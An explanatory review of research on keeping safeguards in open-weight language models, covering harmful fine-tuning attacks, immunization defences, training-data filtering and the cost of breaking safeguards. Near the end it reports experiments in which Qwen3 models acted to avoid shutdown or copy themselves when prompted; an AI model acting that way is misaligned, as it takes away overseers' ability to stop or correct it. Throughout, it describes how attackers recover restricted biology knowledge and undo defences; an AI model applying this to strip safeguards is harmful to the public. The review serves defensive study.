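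Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that harmless training can at first move the weights only in directions that have no effect on safety, then start moving them in directions that do. Suppose weight a matters for a harmless task and weight s matters for the safeguard, both start at 0, and the harmless task's loss is −a + γas. At the start, the gradient moves only a. But as a grows, the second term begins to push on s. After a short time t, a is about t and s is about −γt²/2. If moving s raises the safety loss by ½λs², where λ is now the curvature of that loss, the damage is about λγ²t⁴/8.

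Doubling the training time multiplies this damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove that the damage grows at least this fast early in training when three conditions hold: safety depends sharply on a few directions, harmless training initially avoids them, and the curvature of the harmless task's loss pushes the weights towards them. The strength of that push, γ, depends on the task. A defence that blocks only the initial overlap between harmless training and the safeguard would miss this effect.

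### Whether the assumptions hold for language models

The guarantees for immunization assume that the attacker uses plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, and Nguyen and colleagues also assume that every step uses all the data. Language models have more irregular losses, and people usually train them on small batches with optimizers that adjust the step for each weight. The choice of optimizer matters because a high condition number mainly slows methods that ignore curvature. In the two-weight example, a method that divided each part of the gradient by the corresponding curvature would reach the solution in one step.

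In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten earlier defences protect a model when the attacker varies the training. They applied the defences to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned the resulting models to recover restricted biology knowledge. Every defence failed under at least one ordinary variation in the training. TAR kept the WMDP biology score at about 31% in one of five variations, but in the other four the score passed 60% within about 130 steps on average. Optimizers that estimate curvature undid the earlier defences very easily.

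The paper's own method, SpecDef, raises the curvature so much that ordinary training ruins the model, but it leaves the model's answers before training almost unchanged. At sufficient strength, it also withstood three optimizers that partly account for curvature. However, it blocks harmless training as well.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands this kind of defence can undo it, and that the computation required grows only in proportion to the size of the model. In a model with 360 million weights, undoing the strongest version they tested made each training step take less than three times as long. The proof covers defences that act through the size of the weight matrices, which they argue is the only way to raise curvature without limit. They conclude that slowing training can help prevent accidental loss of a safeguard and deter attackers with little skill or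 money, but cannot provide security against capable ones.

The other main assumption is that harmful and harmless tasks are separable. For Zheng and colleagues, this means that the two datasets vary in sufficiently different directions. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a separation in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most, then fine-tuned the models on maths problems or on harmful answers. Changes along those directions were unusually effective both at improving maths ability and at increasing harmfulness. When they fine-tuned on a mixture of the two and removed the changes along those directions, harmfulness and maths ability fell together.

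This finding makes selective slowing look difficult. It is compatible with the claim by Springer and colleagues that safety depends on a few sensitive directions, because those directions may also be important for other abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produced overlapping internal states. In the setting of Zheng and colleagues, such states are the inputs to the final layer that an attacker trains. Ponkshe and colleagues looked only for linear separations, so tasks might still be separable nonlinearly, but the condition-number definition of immunization also relies on linear directions.

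## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Most of the defences described so far start with a model that already knows a dangerous subject and try to stop attackers from recovering that knowledge. A developer can instead leave the subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on language models they trained from scratch. They used no meta-learning or simulated attacks and did not try to change how the models learn, so their results are a useful comparison for the more elaborate defences.

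### The filter and its cost

The researchers, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, wanted a model that lacked the kind of biology knowledge covered by WMDP. They had a language model pick out 6,178 technical terms from papers in the forget set, then searched every training document for them and flagged any that contained at least two. On labelled test documents, this search caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. An optional second stage used a small text classifier to check the flagged documents and put back those that seemed harmless.

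The strong filter discarded everything the search flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The weak filter also used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0% of documents. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Filtering added less than 1% to the computation, even when the researchers used the classifier in both phases.

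When they measured the results, they found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model can score well above the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any biology. They therefore added two harder versions. One left out 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the options alone. The other hid the options and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability.

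| Accuracy (%) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP biology, without the guessable questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden. Their general ability hardly changed, whereas TAR had lowered its model's MMLU score by more than ten points. The weak filter's apparent gain came almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, and is probably not a real benefit of filtering.

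### How much fine-tuning the models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the missing biology but stayed well below the unfiltered model. The researchers compared them with circuit breaking, which reroutes a model's internal representations of harmful material, alone and combined with latent adversarial training. They estimated that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as these defences. They did not test TAR, a meta-learned defence, because training it takes a lot of compute and careful tuning and others had already found serious faults in it. There is therefore no direct comparison, but TAR's developers claim resistance to only hundreds of steps.

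Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, much as harmless text had largely undone TAR.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 10,000-step result. These were weak models, which the researchers trained only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP biology. On the version of that test without guessable questions, filtering had lowered the score by only eight or nine points, so the attacker had little to recover. Llama 3.1 8B, a stronger model of similar size, scored 64.6% on those questions. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might do better, and that 10,000 steps is not much for someone already able to fine-tune a model. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing time.

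In a statement published by the University of Oxford, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" even after further training. The experiments don't support this stronger claim, since the scores rose with fine-tuning.

### Why absent knowledge takes longer to restore

A small example shows why an attacker might recover suppressed knowledge faster than absent knowledge. Suppose a model stores each fact i in its own weight wᵢ, and one shared weight g controls access to the whole subject. The model's answer about fact i is gwᵢ, the correct answer is always 1, and the loss on each fact is ½(gwᵢ − 1)². After ordinary training, g and every wᵢ equal 1.

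A defence that suppresses the subject might set g to 0 and leave the stored facts unchanged. Suppose an attacker then trains on a single fact with a step size of 0.5. The gradient for g is −1 at first, so the first step raises g to 0.5, and the second raises it to 0.75. Every other fact in the subject is then three-quarters restored, although the attacker trained on none of them.

If the developer filtered the data instead, g is 1 but every wᵢ is 0. The same two steps raise the first fact's weight to 0.75 and leave all the others at 0. To restore a thousand facts, the attacker needs data on all thousand. Real facts are not this independent, and a model that has learned some virology will learn the rest faster. But the example shows how harmless or unrelated text can bring back suppressed knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models that had unlearned material tended to recover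 it after harmless fine-tuning. Ideally, a model retrained without that material would not recover it this way.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, compared restricting knowledge after training with leaving it out of the training data. They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. One model learned biology normally and then underwent RMU, which restricts knowledge by steering internal states on the forget set towards a random direction. It needed 13 million tokens of biology text to reach the unrestricted model's loss. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and earth science as well needed 92 million.

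Filtering may not be the only way to slow relearning. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) tested a design in which the developer can switch off a component, called a sink, associated with a particular body of text. With the sink for the Harry Potter books switched off, the model relearned them about as slowly as a model that had never seen them, whereas ten steps of fine-tuning reversed an ordinary unlearning method.

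### What filtering leaves open

A model can use knowledge that was filtered out of its training data if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. The researchers at first played this down, reasoning that a person who had the material could use it without a model's help. O'Brien (2026) later called that argument a mistake, because AI agents now give even skilled people a great deal of help. O'Brien also worried that the original paper had been too optimistic about filtering, and said that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models.

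A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from the rest of its training data. One reader of O'Brien's 2025 summary objected that a model that knows physics and chemistry could reconstruct dangerous facts it had never read, and that preventing this would mean removing much of its general ability. The 6.9-billion-weight models were probably too weak to test this objection.

Filtering also seems to be better at limiting a model's knowledge than at shaping its attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These models were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than unfiltered models, and they were much easier to mislead with prompts containing several examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, which a developer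 can remove, whereas complying with a harmful request takes no particular knowledge. If so, filtering can restrict what a model knows but can't serve as a refusal safeguard.

The developer must also decide before pretraining which subjects to remove. If another subject later turns out to be dangerous, filtering it out means training the model again. O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 compute contract for their pretraining runs, and larger models cost far more to train.

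Mistakes in labelling the data are just as hard to correct afterwards. Shilov and colleagues tried to make them less harmful by reserving some of a model's weights for the dangerous subject. Text labelled as dangerous could change only the reserved weights, which the researchers set to zero after training. Dangerous text that the labels had missed also tended to change mainly those weights, so setting them to zero removed much of its effect too. In models trained on Wikipedia, the method balanced removing biology and keeping other knowledge better than filtering did, but it needed about 6% more computation to learn general knowledge equally well.

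### Filtering combined with other defences

Circuit breaking makes up for some of the weaknesses of filtering. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering biology questions even when the answer was in the prompt. Adding it to a filtered model also improved resistance to misleading examples in prompts and to direct changes to internal states, with little effect on the other tests. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also supplied the relevant abstract, all the defences failed, alone or combined.

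They also trained filtered models on false biology, using forget-set papers that another language model had rewritten to contain errors. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions but often raised the models' scores on other tests of restricted biology. They suspect the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

A developer may still want a filtered model to refuse dangerous questions rather than answer them badly. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their token-level filter could remove individual words and phrases and keep the rest of a document. After training to refuse medical questions, models filtered at the token level refused new ones about twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary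 questions. Models filtered by removing whole documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They think refusal is easy to teach after token-level filtering because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

### From one billion weights to three trillion

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering weakened the targeted ability proportionally more in larger models. At the largest size, removing medical words from the training data left a model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about 1/30 of the compute.

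AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the largest test so far. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the three-trillion-weight class. It also removed such material from its reinforcement learning environments, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but it still did better than its predecessor.

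The effect is much weaker than in the biology experiments. Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, and someone who understands how software works already knows much of what it takes to break it. The published scores don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the rest.

### Whether filtered models still learn quickly

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how fast their filtered models learned harmless subjects. Their closest experiment checked that the models were familiar with multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 documents containing such questions, after removing any with flagged biology terms. Both improved at predicting the last word of a passage, ending at 61.6% and 61.7%, and both got slightly worse on MMLU. The results give no sign that filtering had harmed the model's ability to adapt, but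 they are only final scores, which reveal little about learning speed. They also don't cover harmless biology close to the missing material, where a difference would be most likely.

There is no obvious reason for a filtered model to learn slowly in general, since it trains in the usual way on most of the usual data. Filtering leaves the attacker with more to teach, whereas SpecDef disrupts training itself. A model that learns faster could reduce the protection from filtering, because it would need less data to learn the missing knowledge.

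Glarou and Jaggi provide some evidence on this. Besides their models with suppression steps during pretraining, they trained others with filtering alone. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size on that kind of text.

| Tokens needed (millions), by number of weights | 113 million | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
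| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

With document filtering alone, the largest model needed slightly less data than the smallest, even though it had to match a stronger unfiltered model. This fits the idea that faster learners recover missing knowledge sooner. Rathi and Radford similarly found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to the compute used for pretraining. But with suppression during pretraining, the largest model needed about five times as much data as the smallest, and Glarou and Jaggi do not yet know why. They used slightly different settings at the largest size and pretrained each model only once.

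All these amounts are far smaller than the 305 million tokens that did not restore the biology scores in *Deep Ignorance*. Part of the difference is probably due to the different measures. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its vocabulary and style, but answering expert questions requires particular facts. Even with suppression, the largest model caught up after fine-tuning on 0.01% as many tokens as it saw in pretraining.

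## The argument that fast learning and lasting safety conflict

If a model learns quickly, an attacker needs less data to teach it whatever its developer removed or suppressed. This suggests a general argument that a developer cannot have both fast learning and lasting safety. It has four premises:

1. A general learner can acquire any task, given enough data and training.
2. Harmful and harmless tasks draw on shared knowledge and skills.
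3. Whatever slows harmful learning therefore slows harmless learning too.
4. Users and developers need models that learn quickly.

The conclusion is that lasting safety makes a model less useful. All four premises are plausible, but the weakest part of the argument is the inference that, because harmful and harmless tasks share skills, a model that is slow to learn harmful tasks will also be slow to learn harmless ones.

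### What it costs to break a safeguard

An attacker with the weights can eventually get a harmful model, if only by overwriting them with those of an unprotected model of the same design. Rosati and colleagues think it is unpromising for a defender to try to trap ordinary training at a point where the loss is high and every small step raises it. They point to theoretical work suggesting that such traps are rare in deep networks, very hard to find and possible to escape.

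But the premise is about what is possible, and a practical defence aims only at cost. The least an attacker has to spend is

cost = min(C_tamper, C_other, C_scratch),

where C_tamper is the cost of breaking the safeguard, C_other is the cost of adapting some other open-weight model, and C_scratch is the cost of training a new one. Researchers usually set the last of these aside. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* leaves attackers who can train from scratch to compute governance, meaning controls on access to large-scale computing. The second term deserves more attention than it gets, since even a perfect defence achieves little if an equally capable unprotected model is available.

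Fine-tuning could become much more expensive and still cost less than training from scratch. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, while pretraining even one of the *Deep Ignorance* models probably cost hundreds or thousands of times as much.

Suppose an attack takes 20 minutes and costs $30. A defence that multiplies the number of steps by 100 would raise that to 33 hours and $3,000, which would deter a merely curious person but not a well-funded group. Rosati and colleagues give the example of a state that wanted to develop weapons, which even a substantial training bill would not stop.

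The attacker may also have to find or write suitable training data, which could cost more than the computing. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model's original training data should increase this obstacle, but the evidence on filtering is less reassuring than the 10,000-step result from *Deep Ignorance* suggested. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a strongly filtered model from that project, its score on WMDP's biology questions passed 60% after about 126 steps in one training variation, but was still at 48% after 510 steps in the other variation they report. The protection seems to depend heavily on how the attacker trains the model.

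The burglary ratings for safes that Qi and colleagues cite also measure how much effort a break-in takes. A 15-minute rating is useful even though an expert can eventually open the safe, and a model could have a similar rating for a stated budget and set of methods.

The comparison is less encouraging in other ways. A fifteen-minute delay helps a safe's owner because an alarm may bring the police, but nobody interrupts a person who is fine-tuning a model at home. A burglar also has to open each safe separately, whereas one attacker can publish the altered weights for everyone. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The protection an open-weight model's safeguards provide therefore depends on how hard they are to remove for the most capable person willing to share the result, rather than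 for a typical attacker.

Qi and colleagues distinguish whether an average user will remove a safeguard by mistake from whether any adversary can remove it on purpose. A defence with a modest rating, such as one that holds for a few hundred steps, could help prevent accidental removal even if it does little against adversaries.

### How much harmful and harmless tasks share

Knowledge of how a disease spreads can help people stop it or spread it. Barez, Fu and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) that this dual use limits any attempt to remove dangerous knowledge. Removing it may damage beneficial uses, and a model may be able to rebuild the missing ability from harmless facts it retains. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work, because the two are closely intertwined.

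When a developer removes one subject from a model's training data, how much the model loses in other subjects depends on how closely they are related to it. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on data with only the biology articles removed, keeping the total amount of training the same. The model was slightly better than an unfiltered model at predicting text about culture, geography and history, because it spent more of its training on such subjects. But it was worse at predicting text about medicine, chemistry and earth science, even though it had trained on the articles about them.

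Although this experiment measured what the model knew rather than how fast it could learn, the evidence from TAR is similar. The TAR-protected model could still improve at economics, but its answers to basic biology questions were garbled before anyone fine-tuned it.

Overlap also affects safeguards when harmless users fine-tune a model. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains mathematically why training on a related subject can bring back suppressed knowledge. Training on one text changes the probabilities the model gives to other texts, and the more strongly the new text is linked in this way to the suppressed material, the more of that material can return. This fits an earlier toy experiment, in which recovery was more successful when the link was stronger. The explanation covers knowledge gained in fine-tuning but not in pretraining, so it may not apply to most of the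 dangerous knowledge in a real model.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* identifies shared syntax as a hidden cause of such recovery. If that is right, users could weaken a safeguard even with texts on an unrelated subject that happen to have a similar sentence structure.

Refusal safeguards raise a similar difficulty. Ponkshe and colleagues found that learning maths and learning to give harmful answers rely heavily on the same directions in the weights, despite having little subject matter in common. They also compared the changes from maths training, harmful training and safety training in pairs. The changes from harmful and safety training were never the most similar pair, which they should have been if harmful training mainly reversed the safety training.

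Researchers can define success in a way that leaves out the difficult cases. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues require a protected model to remain adaptable only for tasks unrelated to the harmful one. A defence could meet this reasonable minimum and still be useless to a university that wants a cell biology tutor.

### Why overlap need not slow everything equally

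Even if harmful and harmless tasks share many skills, a defence might slow the learning of only the skills they do not share. Suppose a harmful task takes 100 hours of training, 20 on skills that harmless tasks also need and 80 on skills specific to the harmful task. If a defence makes only the specific skills ten times slower to learn, the total rises to 820 hours and harmless tasks are unaffected.

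Now suppose that the shared skills take 90 hours to learn and the specific ones take 10. The same defence raises the total to only 190 hours. To reach 820, the defender would have to make the specific skills 73 times slower to learn or slow the learning of shared skills too. So overlap makes selective protection harder, but it is still possible as long as the harmful task needs something that harmless tasks do not and the defender can isolate it.

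Blocking only harmful learning is difficult in a model that already knows a great deal. Rosati and colleagues point out that pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for many tasks, which is why fine-tuning is so quick. A defender cannot easily move the weights far from the harmful solutions while keeping them close to the harmless ones. Their own method, SpecDef, is not selective either, but they suggest that a future version might slow training only on particular kinds of data.

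Some defences, including Nguyen and colleagues' BECON, have already slowed harmful learning more than harmless learning. This counts against the claim that both must slow equally. However, BECON's tests of harmless learning used data very different from the harmful data, and its protection did not last.

Filtering training data avoids this premise because it protects the model by giving an attacker more to teach it, without slowing its learning. A conflict remains, however, because faster learning makes the model less safe unless the developer also filters out more data.

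### Who needs to do the fine-tuning

Li, Wang and colleagues say that open-weight models are valuable largely because they can be adapted. But most users need an adapted model and don't necessarily have to train it themselves. A company can keep the weights private and fine-tune the model for its customers. It can then inspect their data, limit the length of training and test the result before anyone uses it. Under those conditions a safeguard only has to survive a weak attack, and defences such as Booster have given useful protection.

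Monitored fine-tuning services are not fully secure either. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 went through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting disguised harmful data as an open problem. Some users also cannot send confidential data to another company, and others want a model that no company can withdraw. Open weights suit these users because they can run and modify the model without going through a company, but this also means no company can monitor their fine-tuning.

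Users can also adapt a model without changing its weights, by putting documents or examples in the prompt. This makes fast fine-tuning less necessary for some purposes, but the same method also works for restricted subjects, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models.

A developer could also give different users different models. The method of Shilov and colleagues produces two versions from one training run, because the developer can keep a copy of the model from before removing the dangerous knowledge. Vetted researchers working on medicine or defence against biological attacks could use the full version, while everyone else gets the restricted one. This would serve many of the people who work closest to the dangerous subject, but someone has to decide whom to trust, and the full version has to stay private.

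### The problem of correction

A safeguard that resists all retraining also resists repairs. Developers may find after release that a model refuses harmless medical questions or, like the TAR model, complies with more harmful requests outside the restricted subject. The original developer can usually keep an unprotected copy, correct it and apply the defence again, though this may take a lot of compute. People who have only the released weights cannot do this, and they may depend on the model long after its developer has stopped maintaining it.

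In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) describes the problem as a conflict between two kinds of steerability. Authorized steerability is the ability of builders and users to reliably get the behaviour they intend, and unauthorized steerability is the ability of attackers to get behaviour the builders have disallowed. Safety requires high authorized steerability, because people must be able to stop or correct a system, while security requires low unauthorized steerability. At present, according to Hoscilowicz, an open-weight model that its builders can easily steer is also easy for attackers to steer.

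The experiments used versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and 76 scenarios that tested whether a model would do things such as avoid shutdown or copy itself. Hoscilowicz added a short instruction to each prompt that either encouraged or discouraged such behaviour. The 30-billion-weight model trained to follow instructions showed the behaviour 81.7% of the time with encouragement and 2.8% with discouragement. For the raw pretrained version, the figures were 60.0% and 25.4%. The instruction-trained model was therefore easier to steer in both directions. The experiments changed only the prompts, so they illustrate the dilemma but do not show what happens when people change the weights.

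No method in this literature lets a developer retrain a freely modifiable model while preventing an attacker from doing the same. A training step is the same arithmetic whoever performs it, and the weights contain no record of who has permission. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes locks that alter a small set of weights so that the model is useless until someone restores them with a key. These locks control who can use the model, but they do not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones once a user has unlocked it. To let everyone use the model, a developer would have to publish the key.

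*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests cryptographic methods that would prevent unauthorized changes to the weights, but the technology is not ready for large models. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems for computing with encrypted models can handle only tens of millions of weights in practice. Hoscilowicz concludes that withholding the weights is the only widely deployed way to keep authorized steerability high and unauthorized steerability low.

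A defence might instead distinguish changes by their content, whoever makes them. Repairs would be hard to distinguish this way, because a developer fixing a refusal safeguard would probably train the model on the same harmful requests that an attacker uses, paired with better answers. In the simple setting that Zheng and colleagues analysed, a defence that worked only through the condition number would slow the repair as much as the attack, because the inputs are the same. Real language models are more complicated, but of all harmless tasks, repairing a safeguard may overlap most with breaking it.

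### Three senses of "fundamental"

People who call the conflict fundamental may mean that it is logically unavoidable, that it arises whenever harmful and harmless tasks overlap, or that it has affected every method so far. These claims need very different evidence.

Fast learning and lasting safety do not logically conflict, because a model can learn harmless tasks quickly and harmful ones slowly. In the model with two input features, a single change sped up learning on the original task and slowed it on the harmful one. Some related goals do contradict each other, since a model cannot learn every task quickly and also learn some slowly, and a developer cannot repair weights that nobody can change.

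To show that overlap always causes a conflict, researchers would have to prove a lower limit on how much any effective defence must slow learning of a harmless task, given how much that task shares with a harmful one. They would then have to measure the overlap in real models and show that it is large enough to matter. Existing results provide only part of this, because the theory of Zheng and colleagues and the tests by Ponkshe and colleagues cover only linear relationships.

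A recent theorem about AI advice resembles the missing proof. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI that gives public advice to a defender and an attacker whose interests are directly opposed. It proves that, for a broad class of games, advice that always lets the defender work out their best strategy also lets the attacker work out theirs. The proof works because one side's solution makes the other side's much easier to compute. It assumes that the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender and that the AI cannot tell who is asking, so the result would not apply if the AI could vet its users.

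An open-weight model is in a similar position, since its weights are public and it cannot distinguish one trainer from another. But the theorem is about advice, not fine-tuning, and it rules out only advice that is as helpful as possible. In another of the paper's examples, the defender's expected payoff is one half whether the AI reveals all its information or gives no advice. The payoff rises to three quarters if the AI reveals only the facts that the defender can exploit. So choosing carefully what to release can favour one side even when both want the same information.

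The most limited claim is that fast learning and lasting safety conflict only under present methods. Showing this would require a defence that passes outside tests against unfamiliar attacks while the model still learns related harmless subjects at normal speed. Li and colleagues found that four immunization methods overfit to the attacker they simulated, so that in many cases a different attacker could restore the harmful ability almost as well as in an unprotected model. Simulating more varied attacks might fix this, as it partly did for TAR and ResAlign. But repeated failures would also be expected if such a defence were impossible, so failures alone cannot settle whether the claim is true.

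Rosati and colleagues prove that an informed attacker can undo defences that work by slowing training, which is stronger evidence against these defences than a series of failures. The attacker's overhead also grows much more slowly than the strength of the defence. In a small test model, making the defence a hundred times as strong raised the overhead only about two and a half times. This limits how secure such defences can be, however much usefulness is sacrificed. The researchers suggest alternatives: special hardware that verifies what is running, encryption, and ways of compiling a model into a protected form. These measures restrict what people can do with a model after they download it, so a developer who adopted them would no longer be releasing open weights in the usual sense.
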